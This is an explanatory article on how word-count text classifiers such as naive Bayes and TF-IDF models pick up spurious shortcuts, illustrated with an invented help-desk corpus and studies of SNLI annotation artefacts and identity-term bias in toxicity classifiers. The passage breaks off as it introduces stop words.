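# Text classifiers that rely on repeated and frequent words instead of meaning, and how to detect it

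## Classifying text by counting words, and what a shortcut is

Text classification assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories. Spam filters do this with email, and help desks do it to send customers' messages to the right team. Many of the programs that do this, called text classifiers, rely on little more than how often each word occurs. They need little computing power and are often accurate. But word counts alone do not distinguish words related to a category's meaning from words that merely appear more often in it, for example because a form prints them. A classifier that relies on words from the form can do very well in testing and then fail when someone redesigns the form.

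### Training and testing a classifier

According to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the most common way to build a text classifier is supervised learning. People label each document in a collection by hand with its correct category, and a learning algorithm uses these examples to find a rule for categorizing new documents. People can also write the rules themselves, and some very good systems include such rules, but handwritten rules break easily when the data change.

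A feature is any measurable property of a text that a classifier can use. Here it is usually the presence or count of one word, though a spam filter might also use the fact that a subject line is all in capitals. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a number, called its weight, and adds up the results to score a category. In an example from Stanford University lecture slides on classifying reviews, "awesome" has a weight of +10, "mediocre" has −2 and "abysmal" has −10. The classifier adds the weights of the words that are present, plus a constant, and labels the review positive if the sum is high. With more than two categories, it calculates a sum for each and chooses the category with the highest.

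Training means choosing the weights from the labelled documents. Naive Bayes and logistic regression are two standard methods, and they turn counts into weights in different ways. Both use only the documents and their labels, with no description of what the categories mean, so any word that helps predict the labels can get a large weight.

Developers test a classifier on labelled documents that they held back from training. *A Brief Survey of Text Mining* (Allahyari, Pouriyeh and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical procedure, which is to set aside a random fraction of the documents as a test set, train on the rest, and compare the classifier's labels on the test set with the true ones. Accuracy is the share of test documents that the classifier labels correctly. Jurafsky and Martin add a development set, for tuning, and cross-validation, which means splitting the data into, say, ten parts,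 training ten classifiers that each leave out a different part, and averaging their errors on the parts left out.

Accuracy can be misleading when one category is rare. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, 100 tweets in a million are about a company's pies, so a program that always answers "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate. The failure shows up in other measures because the program finds none of the tweets about pie. But those measures may not show that a classifier relies on misleading words, such as those in a printed footer, because it can still find nearly every message in a category and raise few false alarms.

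### The bag of words

Most count-based classifiers represent a text as a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs and discards word order. The Stanford NLP Group's *Term frequency and weighting* gives the standard example of "Mary is quicker than John" and "John is quicker than Mary", which have opposite meanings but the same bag. The customer messages "the app is down, not the website" and "the website is down, not the app" report different faults, but they also have the same bag. Each contains "the" twice and every other word once.

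Some classifiers recover a little of the word order by counting pairs of neighbouring words as well as single words. But a pair such as "ticket number" can mislead them as easily as "ticket" can.

A bag of words also treats every word as a separate symbol. "Invoice" is no closer to "bill" than to "router", so what the classifier learns about one word doesn't help it with the others. An embedding is a learned vector for a word or a text, and items used in similar ways have vectors near each other. A classifier trained on embeddings of messages about invoices can therefore use some of what it learned when a message mentions a bill instead. It may still rely on misleading words.

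### Why people still count words

Ahmed, Sheridan and colleagues (2026) write in *Common TF-IDF Variants Arise as Key Components in the Test Statistic* that embeddings have largely replaced word counts in current text analysis, but that counts remain useful where resources are short or transparency matters. These counts are usually TF-IDF scores, which multiply the number of times a word occurs in a document by a factor that shrinks as more documents contain the word.

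The most obvious reason to classify text by counting words is speed. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (Sada, Mishin and colleagues, 2026) compared a naive Bayes classifier on TF-IDF scores with large language models. On news articles in four topics, naive Bayes scored 89.1% after training on 10,000 labelled examples, and a language model with 27 billion parameters scored 89.0% with no examples. Naive Bayes took 0.03 milliseconds per text, while the language model took about 13 seconds. On Amazon reviews, where the task was to tell praise from complaint, the language models scored up to 98.0%, against 88.2% for naive Bayes. Whether counting words is a good choice therefore depends on the task and on having labelled examples.

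Counting words seems to work well on help-desk text. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) compared classifiers using 47,837 IT support requests in eight categories. Logistic regression on TF-IDF scores was right 84.7% of the time, and a support vector machine, another linear classifier, 86.3%. DistilBERT, a small neural language model that Gupta fine-tuned on the same requests, reached 87.7%. The best prompted language model reached only 47.7% on a sample of 1,000 requests, but I would put little weight on that figure as a measure of language models in general. The prompted models were small and had only the category names and at most 24 examples to go on, while the other classifiers learned from 33,486 labelled requests.

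Zschache and Hartwig (2025), in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, used a much smaller dataset of 378 public statements about where Germany should store nuclear waste, with half of them for training. A linear model on TF-IDF scores of short character sequences, which suit German compounds, used the least energy and was still more accurate than several large language models that had no training examples. The most accurate model was also linear but used sentence embeddings, so the embeddings did improve accuracy on this task.

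The other reason is transparency. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, a 2026 paper, uses logistic regression because each learned weight shows directly what a feature contributes to each category. The same paper uses TF-IDF with logistic regression as a baseline, a simple method that a more elaborate one should beat. The simple method sometimes does better, as in *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), where TF-IDF classifiers scored 89.9% over six tasks and a fine-tuned neural encoder scored 84.2%. That comparison measures only accuracy and cost, not sensitivity to wording, so it doesn't show which words the TF-IDF classifiers relied on.

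### An invented help desk

Suppose a company has collected 3,000 help-desk messages, 1,000 in each of the categories billing, outage and account. Each message is 50 words long, including a footer added by the web form that customers use. The billing footer happens to repeat the word "ticket" more often than the other footers do. The word appears only in the footers.

| Word | Billing | Outage | Account |
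|---|---|---|---|
| "ticket" | 4 times in every message | 2 times in every message | 2 times in every message |
| "invoice" | 1,000 times in total | 50 times in total | 50 times in total |
| "down" | 50 times in total | 1,000 times in total | 50 times in total |

The company and its messages are invented, but the footer resembles text found in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of around 18,000 online posts on 20 topics that researchers have long used to test classifiers. The software library scikit-learn offers an option to strip headers, signatures and quotations from the posts, since these can make the task "too easy". According to the note that accompanied the option, *ENH Add filters on newsgroup text*, many classifiers have "nntp", "posting" and "host" among their most informative features. All three words come from NNTP-Posting-Host, an automatic header line that appears more often in some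 groups than in others, and they would be useless for recognising a topic anywhere else.

### Spurious correlations, shortcuts and reliance

In the invented corpus, both "invoice" and "ticket" correlate with billing. "Invoice" does so because billing messages are about invoices. The correlation between "ticket" and billing is spurious because it holds in the collected data but does not come from what the category means. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a correlation between an input feature and the target as spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way.

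Under this definition, the strength of the correlation does not matter. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the category, which does not fit a footer that identifies every billing message. *Navigating Shortcuts* rejects that condition, rightly it seems, because even a perfect correlation can be spurious. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. If the company wanted to know which version of the form a customer had used, the footer would be the relevant feature and the word "invoice" would be a distraction.

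A spurious correlation is a fact about the data. It becomes a shortcut when a trained classifier uses it to make predictions, a distinction that *ShortcutProbe* (2025) also draws. Reliance is how much the classifier's output changes because of a feature, not how strongly the feature correlates with the category. A classifier that gave "ticket" a weight of zero for every category would not rely on it, although the word would be just as common in billing messages.

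The general idea of shortcut learning goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that researchers already knew of cases under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the faces of the people who asked them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* treats these cases as one problem and defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on the usual benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real use.

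One of their cases, much like the footer, is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and its predictions relied largely on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

### Why held-out accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when position no longer indicated the shape, it did no better than random guessing. At least three rules would have fitted the training pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number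 of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also work on new pictures of the same kind, so a test on those pictures cannot show which rule the network has learned.

The help desk is in the same position. In any random test set taken from the 3,000 messages, every billing message has "ticket" four times and every other message has it twice, as in training. A rule that answers "billing" whenever "ticket" appears four times will therefore make no mistakes in identifying billing messages. A rule based on "invoice" may well make some, because the word also appears in the other two categories, so the rule that relies on the footer may score higher. Neither a bigger test set nor cross-validation would help, because every message came through the same form.

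The classifier may also use the footer for only part of the task. "Ticket" cannot separate the outage class from the account class, so the classifier needs words such as "down" for that. A high overall accuracy could then come from relevant words in one part of the task and the footer in another.

Telling the rules apart requires out-of-distribution data, meaning test data whose word-category correlations differ from those of the training data. One example is messages that arrive after the company has given all its forms the same footer. Their correct categories are as clear as before, which Geirhos and colleagues ask of a good test of this kind, but the rule that counts "ticket" now fails. A drop in accuracy on new data shows that something has changed, but attributing the drop to the footer requires a more controlled comparison, because customers may also have started to write about new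 products.

Worst-group accuracy narrows things down. One forms groups by crossing the true category with the presence of the suspect feature, works out the accuracy in each group, and reports the lowest:

worst-group accuracy = min over (y, a) of accuracy(y, a)

Here y is the true category and a records whether the feature is present. For the help desk, a would record whether "ticket" occurs four times, since every message contains the word. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) calls this the standard metric for whether models use spurious correlations, and treats a large gap between average and worst-group accuracy as a strong indicator that they do. The gap doesn't prove it, because a group can also be difficult for other reasons.

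Worst-group accuracy can also miss a shortcut when the corpus lacks the groups that would expose it. In the invented corpus, those groups are billing messages with two occurrences of "ticket" and outage or account messages with four, and neither group is present. A classifier that depends heavily on the footer could therefore have excellent worst-group accuracy on the groups that do exist. To expose the shortcut, someone would first have to collect or write the missing messages.

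## How a count-based classifier turns repetition into evidence

Naive Bayes estimates how probable a text would be if it came from each category, and chooses the category with the highest result. The version that works on word counts, multinomial naive Bayes, treats a text as a series of words drawn at random from the category's training documents. This is unrealistic, but it makes the method fast and the effect of a repeated word easy to calculate.

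### The naive Bayes score

If the draws are independent, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, and a word that occurs ten times enters the product ten times. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

score(c) = log P(c) + Σ f(w) × log P(w | c)

P(c) is the prior, meaning the share of training documents that belong to category c. In the sum, f(w) is the number of times the word w occurs in the text, and P(w | c) is the word's share of all the words in the category. The logarithm of that share is the word's weight. The classifier estimates the share by counting:

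P(w | c) = (N(w, c) + 1) / (N(c) + V)

N(w, c) is how often the word occurs in the category's training documents, N(c) is the total number of words in them, and V is the number of different words in the whole vocabulary. Without the added 1, a word that never occurred in a category would have zero probability there and rule the category out, however well the rest of the text fitted.

Each category in the invented help-desk corpus has 1,000 messages of 50 words, for a total of 50,000 words. The priors are equal, so they cancel, and adding 1 to such large counts changes almost nothing. "Ticket" appears 4,000 times in billing messages and 2,000 times in outage messages, so each occurrence adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the score for billing relative to outage. "Down" is 20 times as common in outage messages as in billing messages, so each occurrence adds ln 20, or 3.00, to the score for outage relative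 to billing.

Now suppose a customer replies to an old thread to report that the website is down. The mail program quotes the footers of five earlier messages, all from the outage form, so the reply contains "down" once and "ticket" ten times, twice in each footer. "Ticket" adds 10 × ln 2 = 6.93 for billing and "down" adds 3.00 for outage. The classifier therefore calculates that billing is about 51 times as probable as outage and sends the message to the billing team. Every "ticket" counts towards billing, even in a footer from the outage form, because the word is more common in billing messages. Five occurrences are enough to outweigh one "down".

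This calculation ignores the other words. They would shift the result slightly towards outage, because "ticket" makes up a larger share of the billing text, leaving a smaller share for everything else. If the other words otherwise occur in the same proportions in both categories, each adds about 0.04 for outage, and it would take about 90 of them to reverse the result.

### Burstiness and the independence assumption

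The sum gives the tenth "ticket" the same weight as the first. That would be right if the words of a text were independent draws, but a word that has occurred once in a document tends to occur there again, which is called burstiness. Sharoff (2020), in *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora*, cites the linguist Adam Kilgarriff's example of "whelk", a rare word that is likely to appear in nearly every sentence of a text about whelks.

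In *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers* (2003), Rennie, Shih and colleagues measured how badly the multinomial model fits text with repeated words. They took words of similar overall frequency and counted how often each occurred in documents of similar length. Under the model, the probability that an average word occurs nine times in a document is 10^-21.28, so low that one would not expect to see it in all the news stories ever written. In the actual documents, the figure was 10^-4.34, or about one in 22,000.

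Burstiness varies greatly from word to word. Ahmed and colleagues fitted a model to 20 Newsgroups in which a word's probability can differ between documents. In the fitted model, one occurrence of "ambulance" makes the next word in the same post about 470 times as likely to be "ambulance". One occurrence of "the" raises the chance that the next word is "the" by only 18%.

Related words also appear close together. Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026), in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, replaced the words of 28 literary and scientific texts with embeddings and found the 20 main directions in which the meaning of each text varied. They measured the gaps between the words that lay furthest along each direction. In every text and for every direction, these words were more clustered than in a shuffled copy of the text. A message that mentions an invoice is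 therefore more likely to mention a payment too, so adding the weights of the two words overstates the evidence.

The extreme case is a fixed phrase. In an example from Rennie and colleagues, a classifier has to separate documents about Boston from documents about San Francisco, and each city's name is equally common in its own documents. "San" and "Francisco" almost always occur together, but naive Bayes adds a separate weight for each word. It therefore assigns a document with "Boston" five times and "San Francisco" three times to San Francisco, because it counts six words for San Francisco and five for Boston.

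The same paper describes a real case in which the classifier had to pick out news stories about barley. With one setting of the smoothing (the constant added to each count), it did best with a handicap of 94.6 against the barley category, on the same logarithmic scale as the scores. The prior, calculated from the number of barley stories, gave a handicap of only 5.43. Rennie and colleagues think the independence assumption probably caused the difference.

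Naive Bayes can work even when its probabilities are far off. The usual explanation, given in *A Comparison of Event Models for Naive Bayes Text Classification* (McCallum and Nigam, 1998), is that the decision depends only on which category scores higher, so an error that affects all categories equally does no harm. For example, if nine occurrences of a word are absurdly and equally improbable in the billing and outage models, the error cancels. But the classifier multiplies any difference between the categories by the word's count, so even a small difference decides the result if the word occurs often enough. A quoted footer can repeat a word any number of times without the customer writing anything.

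Bursts also distort the training counts. Naive Bayes gives "down" the same weight whether its 1,000 occurrences in the outage category come from 1,000 messages or from 100 messages with ten each. Sharoff found many inflated counts in ukWac, a collection of nearly two billion words from British websites. Programming manuals raised the count for "library", and journal titles in bibliographies raised the count for "cancer". The count for "HMS" was inflated by a table that repeated it for each ship, and the count for "search" partly by website menus.

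### Logistic regression and support vector machines

Logistic regression and linear support vector machines also add up counts multiplied by weights. Rennie and colleagues note that the boundary between two categories has exactly the same form as in naive Bayes:

b + Σ f(w) × weight(w) = 0

where b is a constant. The methods differ in how they choose b and the weights. Naive Bayes works out each word's weight from that word's own counts. Logistic regression turns the scores into probabilities and adjusts all the weights together until the correct labels of the training documents are as probable as it can make them, usually with a penalty on large weights. A support vector machine looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the categories, so the documents near the boundary determine the weights. Both methods can take TF-IDF scores in place of counts without any change to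 the form of the sum.

Logistic regression chooses the weights together, which largely solves the problem of San Francisco but not the problem of the footers. If two words always occur together, it can divide between them the weight that one word would have had.

A logistic regression could separate billing from the other two categories by the word "ticket" alone. In training, the word occurs four times in each billing message and twice in each of the others, so the boundary falls at three occurrences and the score is w × (f − 3), where f is the number of occurrences and w is the learned weight. A normal billing message scores w and a normal outage message −w. The reply with five footers contains the word ten times and scores 7w, far more than any real billing message. No training message had more than four occurrences, so the training data could not correct this. The weight will also be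 large, because the rule makes no mistakes in training and a larger w always improves the fit, so only the penalty limits it.

### Damping the counts

The most direct remedy is to make each further occurrence of a word count for less. Rennie and colleagues found that word counts roughly follow a power law, in which probability falls much more slowly as the count rises than it does in the multinomial model. The multinomial probability of f occurrences is proportional to θ^f, where θ is the word's share of the text, while the power-law probability is proportional to θ^log(1 + f). Replacing f with log(1 + f) in the ordinary naive Bayes formula therefore approximates the power law. A base-2 logarithm leaves counts of 0 and 1 unchanged and shrinks higher counts.

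With the original weights, the reply with five footers comes out as follows.

| Value of a word that occurs f times | "ticket", ten times, for billing | "down", once, for outage | Category chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 10 × ln 2 = 6.93 | ln 20 = 3.00 | billing |
| log2(1 + f) | 3.46 × ln 2 = 2.40 | ln 20 = 3.00 | outage |
| 1 if present | 1 × ln 2 = 0.69 | ln 20 = 3.00 | outage |

With damping, the error takes more repetitions but can still happen. With 20 occurrences of "ticket", billing would win again. If the classifier records only whether a word appears, no number of footers will make billing win.

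Retraining on the changed counts helps further. After damping, the footers contribute 2.32 to each billing message and 1.58 to each of the others, instead of 4 and 2, so the weight of "ticket" also shrinks. If the classifier records only presence, the word has the same count in all three categories and practically no weight. But the invented corpus makes this remedy look better than it is, because the forms differ only in how often they print the word. If only the billing form printed some word, that word's presence would identify billing messages perfectly, and binary counts would preserve the shortcut.

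Sharoff limits bursts differently, by capping how much a single text can add to a word's total. The cap depends on the word's typical share of the texts that contain it, so it lowers the counts only from texts where that share is unusually high. In ukWac, it reduced the count for "library" from 375,084 to 277,385. Sharoff designed the cap to produce a reliable list of common words and did not test it on a classifier, but the same calculation could stop a few repetitive messages from setting a word's weight.

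Length normalisation deals with long documents. Rennie and colleagues compared news stories of up to 80 words with stories of 80 to 160 words. The second group was on average twice as long, but a word was more likely to occur five times in it than to occur twice in the first group. They therefore divided each count by the square root of the sum of all the squared counts in the document:

f′(w) = f(w) / √(Σ f(v)²)

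where v runs over all the words in the document. This keeps a single long document from dominating the weights in training. It does nothing for the customer with the five footers, because it divides the counts of "ticket" and "down" by the same number. When the priors are equal, the category with the higher score stays the same.

### How much the corrections gain

Rennie and colleagues damped word counts, normalised for document length, discounted common words as TF-IDF does, and changed the weights in two ways. They estimated each category's weights from the documents outside it, which evens out the amount of data when some categories are small. They also scaled each category's weights so that a category full of linked words, such as "San" and "Francisco", gains no advantage.

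The test data were company web pages (Industry Sector), 20 Newsgroups and Reuters news stories. The figures for the first two are accuracies. Those for Reuters are break-even points, the values at which precision (the share of documents assigned to a category that belong there) equals recall (the share of the category's documents that the classifier finds). The micro figure pools all decisions, and the macro figure gives each category equal weight.

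| Collection | Plain naive Bayes | Changed weights | Changed weights and counts | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry Sector | 58.2% | 88.9% | 92.3% | 93.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 84.8% | 85.7% | 86.1% | 86.2% |
| Reuters, micro | 73.9% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 88.7% |
| Reuters, macro | 27.0% | 54.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

The largest gain probably has little to do with repetition. Other researchers had reached 84.8% on Industry Sector with plain naive Bayes by tuning the smoothing, and Rennie and colleagues got similar results when they did the same. The difference between the third and fourth columns is better evidence about repetition, because only the treatment of the counts changes. That change adds 0.4 points on 20 Newsgroups and 3.4 on Industry Sector, but 6.2 and 9.9 on Reuters. Length normalisation helped most, then damping, and the discount for common words seemed to matter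 least. The support vector machine also used the transformed counts, so the last column doesn't show how it would perform without them.

The published procedure transforms the training documents but multiplies the weights by the raw counts of the new document, so ten occurrences of "ticket" in a help-desk message would still count ten times. Protecting against quoted footers requires damping the counts in new messages as well.

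### TF-IDF

TF-IDF adjusts counts by how widespread a word is. The standard formula, as Ahmed and colleagues give it, is

TF-IDF(w, d) = f(w, d) × ln(D / D(w))

where f(w, d) is the number of times the word w occurs in document d, D is the number of documents in the collection, and D(w) is the number that contain the word. The logarithm is the inverse document frequency. Rennie and colleagues justify it by pointing out that common words are seldom related to a category, but chance differences can make them seem so, and because they occur so often even small differences in weight can sway the result.

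All 3,000 help-desk messages contain "ticket", so its inverse document frequency is ln(3,000 / 3,000) = 0 and the footer drops out of the calculation. But scikit-learn's default formula adds 1 to the logarithm, so "ticket" would keep its full count there (before any length normalisation). Some developers delete the most common words instead. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Mobile Money Scan Messages in Ghana* (2026), which tested naive Bayes and a linear support vector machine on scam messages, damped the counts and dropped any term found in more than 90% of the messages.

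None of this works if the form prints a word only on billing messages. That word would appear in a third of the corpus, so its factor would be ln 3, or 1.10. "Down" appears in at most 1,100 messages, so its factor is at least 1.00. The formula would treat the two words almost alike because it ignores category labels and measures only how widespread a word is. Keyword rankings built from TF-IDF have the same weakness.

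Researchers first used TF-IDF because it worked, and theoretical justifications came later. Ahmed and colleagues derive similar scores by comparing two statistical models of how a word is spread over a collection of documents. In the first, the word has the same probability in every document. In the second, its probability varies, so it can be frequent in a few documents and absent from most. The statistic that measures how much better the second model fits has two close relatives of TF-IDF among its main terms. One uses the word's full count and the other uses only whether the word appears, and the statistic depends on the difference between them. In a simulation, the statistic had a correlation of 0.93 with the word's total TF-IDF score. Ahmed and colleagues do not calculate p-values, so their method scores burstiness but is not a complete significance test.

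The derivation helps explain why a high TF-IDF score means that a word is concentrated in few documents. Topical words often fit this pattern, but so do the words in a signature that one customer adds to every message in a long thread.

The new score has no clear practical advantage over TF-IDF. With naive Bayes on 20 Newsgroups, its accuracy was 80%, against 81% for TF-IDF. On R8, a set of Reuters stories in eight categories, both reached 94%, but the new score did worse in the small categories. F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.76 over the eight categories for the new score and 0.88 for TF-IDF. The classifier found only 30% of the grain stories using the new score, but all of them using TF-IDF.

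Plain counts sometimes beat TF-IDF. In *An Extensive Evaluation of Machine Learning and Deep Learning Approaches* (2026), a comparison of classifiers on Amazon reviews, plain counts were slightly more accurate with most models.

### Whether to count repeats at all

Although repeated words cause trouble, counting them can make a classifier more accurate than ignoring them. The best-known evidence comes from McCallum and Nigam, who compared multinomial naive Bayes with a version that records only whether each word is present. On five collections, the multinomial version made 27% fewer errors on average, but the difference varied widely. The best accuracy on company web pages was 74% with counts and 46% without, while on university web pages it was 86% with counts and 87% without. Schneider (2003), in *A Comparison of Event Models for Naive Bayes Anti-Spam E-Mail Filtering*, also found that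 using counts was slightly more accurate on two collections of email.

In McCallum and Nigam's example of how counts can help, their software replaced every number in the Reuters stories with the same symbol. Every story has a date, so the symbol's presence doesn't indicate the topic, but stories about company earnings contain many more numbers than others. Similarly, "ticket" is in every help-desk message but is more frequent in one category. The numbers are relevant because earnings reports are about figures, and the footer is irrelevant, but the counts don't distinguish the two cases.

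The 27% does not isolate the effect of repeats, because the version without counts also includes a probability for every vocabulary word absent from the text, which the multinomial version leaves out. A fairer comparison keeps the multinomial formula and replaces every count above 1 with 1. On short and medium-length texts, this usually changes accuracy very little and sometimes improves it. Counts seem to help more in long documents, though still not much.

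There is a theoretical reason to expect this. In the approximation that Ahmed and colleagues use for bursty words, the parameter for how readily a word appears enters the formula once if the word is present, however often it occurs. If two categories differed only in that parameter, the first occurrence would supply nearly all the evidence. But the approximation wouldn't protect the help desk, because "ticket" is not bursty in the training messages. It occurs four times in every billing message and twice in each of the others, so a model that learned each word's burstiness from these messages would still give every repeat nearly its full weight.

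Repeated words can also help with one task and hurt another. In *An Enhanced Model-based Approach for Short Text Clustering*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) discuss a variant of naive Bayes that raises a word's count in a category each time the word occurs in the new text. They cite earlier work that found this variant worse at classification because it overemphasised repeated words. For clustering, which groups texts without labels, they consider the same emphasis an advantage because it lets the method account for burstiness.

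SpamBayes, an early open-source spam filter, counted each word in a message only once. Peters (2004), in *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes TextClassifiers*, a mailing-list reply about the paper by Rennie and colleagues, explains that treating a message as a set of words worked better in the developers' tests than treating it as a bag, which keeps the counts. They had not tried taking the logarithm of the counts, which Peters describes as "somewhere between" the two. The result may not carry over to naive Bayes, because SpamBayes combined its evidence by a different method that made use of correlations between words. Peters thought these correlations helped the filter far more often than they hurt it.

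Spammers also chose their words to get past filters. If a filter adds up word weights, a spammer can keep the sales pitch and add words from ordinary correspondence until the total looks innocent. If the filter counts every occurrence, a single innocent word might be enough when repeated often, just as the footers outweighed "down". If it records only whether each word appears, the spammer needs many different innocent words, but a few paragraphs copied from a news story would supply them.

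## How uninformative words become tied to a category, and when the tie counts as spurious

In the invented help desk, the web forms tied "ticket" to billing. People who write or collect training examples can create the same kind of tie without noticing. The best-documented case is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a large set of sentence pairs used to train programs to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

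### Annotators' habits

For the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a photo caption, called the premise, and wrote three new sentences, called hypotheses. One had to be definitely true given the caption (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). An easy way to contradict a caption is to deny that anyone is doing what it describes. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith) reports that "nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions in the training set and only 13 other examples. A classifier can therefore label nearly all the examples containing "nobody" correctly without comparing the hypothesis with the premise.

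In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) call such patterns annotation artefacts. They trained fastText, a classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of single words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. Nobody can judge whether a hypothesis follows from a caption without seeing the caption, so the classifier should have scored little better than the 34.3% achieved by always choosing the most common category. It scored 67.0% on this corpus, and 52% to 54% on MultiNLI, a similar corpus with more varied texts, where always choosing the most common category scores about 35%.

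The words that predict each label suggest how the workers saved time. For entailments, they seem to have replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For neutral sentences, they added details that the caption did not specify, such as "tall" or "sad". "Sleeping" predicts contradiction because it conflicts with almost any activity in a photo.

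Gururangan and colleagues also tested three neural models that read both sentences. The most accurate scored 93.4% on the SNLI test examples that fastText had classified correctly and 72.7% on those it had misclassified. The models probably relied on the artefacts, but the gap does not show how much, because the second group may be harder for other reasons.

Text written by language models shows similar patterns. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three models the instructions that the crowd workers had received, then trained a naive Bayes classifier on individual words in the hypotheses. The classifier scored 64% on hypotheses written by people, 80% on those from Mistral 7B, 85% on those from Llama 2 and 92% on those from GPT-4. GPT-4 had used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions.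 These models are old, and newer ones may write more varied sentences, but the original corpus still has its artefacts. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, a 2026 paper, lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top signs of contradiction for a model given only the hypothesis.

### Instructions and templates

Some of the workers' habits may have come from their instructions. Gururangan and colleagues think the one example in the SNLI guidelines, a caption about two dogs running through a field, probably primed the workers. The entailed sentence mentioned "animals outdoors", the neutral one said that some puppies were running "to catch a stick", and the contradiction put the pets on a couch. "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of entailment, and clauses that state a purpose became a sign of neutral sentences.

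Other datasets provide more direct evidence. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets, mostly for question answering. They identified the most common wording pattern in each dataset's instructions and searched for it in the examples that workers then wrote. On average, the pattern occurred in 73% of the instruction examples and about 60% of the collected ones. In one dataset's section on event duration, every instruction example contained "how long", as did 87.6% of the collected test questions. For two of the datasets, they also compared questions written with and without instruction examples, and the dominant pattern was much less frequent without them.

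A pattern helps a classifier only if it is more common in some categories than in others. This happens when each category has its own model sentence, as in SNLI, or its own template, as with the help-desk footers.

### Differences between sources

"Cat" is another sign of contradiction in SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues suggest this is because many of the original photos showed dogs, and a cat is an obvious choice for a false sentence about a dog. The link might not have appeared with captions from a different photo collection.

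Merging sources can create a tie that neither source had alone. Suppose the help desk combines 1,000 emails, of which 800 are about outages and 200 about billing, with 1,000 web messages in the opposite proportions. Every email contains "regards" and no web message does. Within the emails alone, "regards" therefore doesn't help predict the category. In the combined collection, 80% of the messages that contain it are about outages, compared with 50% of all messages. A classifier can likewise use the header lines in 20 Newsgroups to identify where a post came from.

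*When More is Less* (2023) documents this problem in medical data, where combining records from two hospitals can tie a disease to the hospital. Giving both hospitals the same share of patients with the disease often, but not always, improved worst-group accuracy.

### Uneven mention of groups

Sometimes the skew comes from what people write about, not from a form or instruction. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues released CivilComments, a collection of about 1.8 million reader comments for testing toxicity classifiers, in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). They define a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it might make someone leave the discussion. The comments appeared on independent English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias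 in Regression* (2023). Crowd workers rated every comment for toxicity and, for about 450,000 of them, marked which identity groups the comment mentioned.

| Group mentioned | Share toxic | Number of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexual | 28.4% | 10,997 |
| Heterosexual | 22.8% | 1,291 |
| Transgender | 21.3% | 2,499 |
| Male | 15.0% | 44,484 |
| Female | 13.7% | 53,429 |
| All comments | 8.0% | 1,804,875 |

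The labels show only that a comment mentions a group. As *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) points out, a toxic comment that mentions a group is not necessarily an attack on it. Comments that mention heterosexual people are also toxic far more often than average, perhaps because arguments about sexuality tend to be heated.

About 7,900 of the 10,997 comments that mention homosexual people are harmless. But compared with the whole collection, the odds that such a comment is toxic are about 4.6 times as high. If a single word marked exactly these comments, a classifier that learned from those rates would count the word as evidence of toxicity wherever it appeared, including in a polite comment by a gay reader. (The true figure for any one word would differ, because people refer to groups in many ways, and Borkan and colleagues deliberately selected some of the comments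 that they had labelled for identity.)

Borkan and colleagues found a severe case of this in an early version of Perspective, a public toxicity classifier. They tested it on 77,000 simple sentences made from templates, half of them toxic, with 50 identity terms. Given a harmless sentence with "homosexual" and a toxic sentence with a different term, the classifier gave the toxic one the higher score only 43% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

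Later classifiers trained on CivilComments itself have a milder form of the problem. Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023), in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, compared 16 neural models and found that all tended to mistake harmless comments about identity groups for toxic ones. In *WILDS* (2020), a set of tests for classifiers under changed conditions, a standard neural model classified 92.2% of the comments correctly overall, but only 56.0% in the group where it did worst.

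### Function words

"Nobody" and "homosexual" at least have meanings that someone might connect with the category. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) asked whether stop words can also reveal the category. Stop words are very common words, such as "and", "of" and "the", that mainly serve grammar and that developers often delete.

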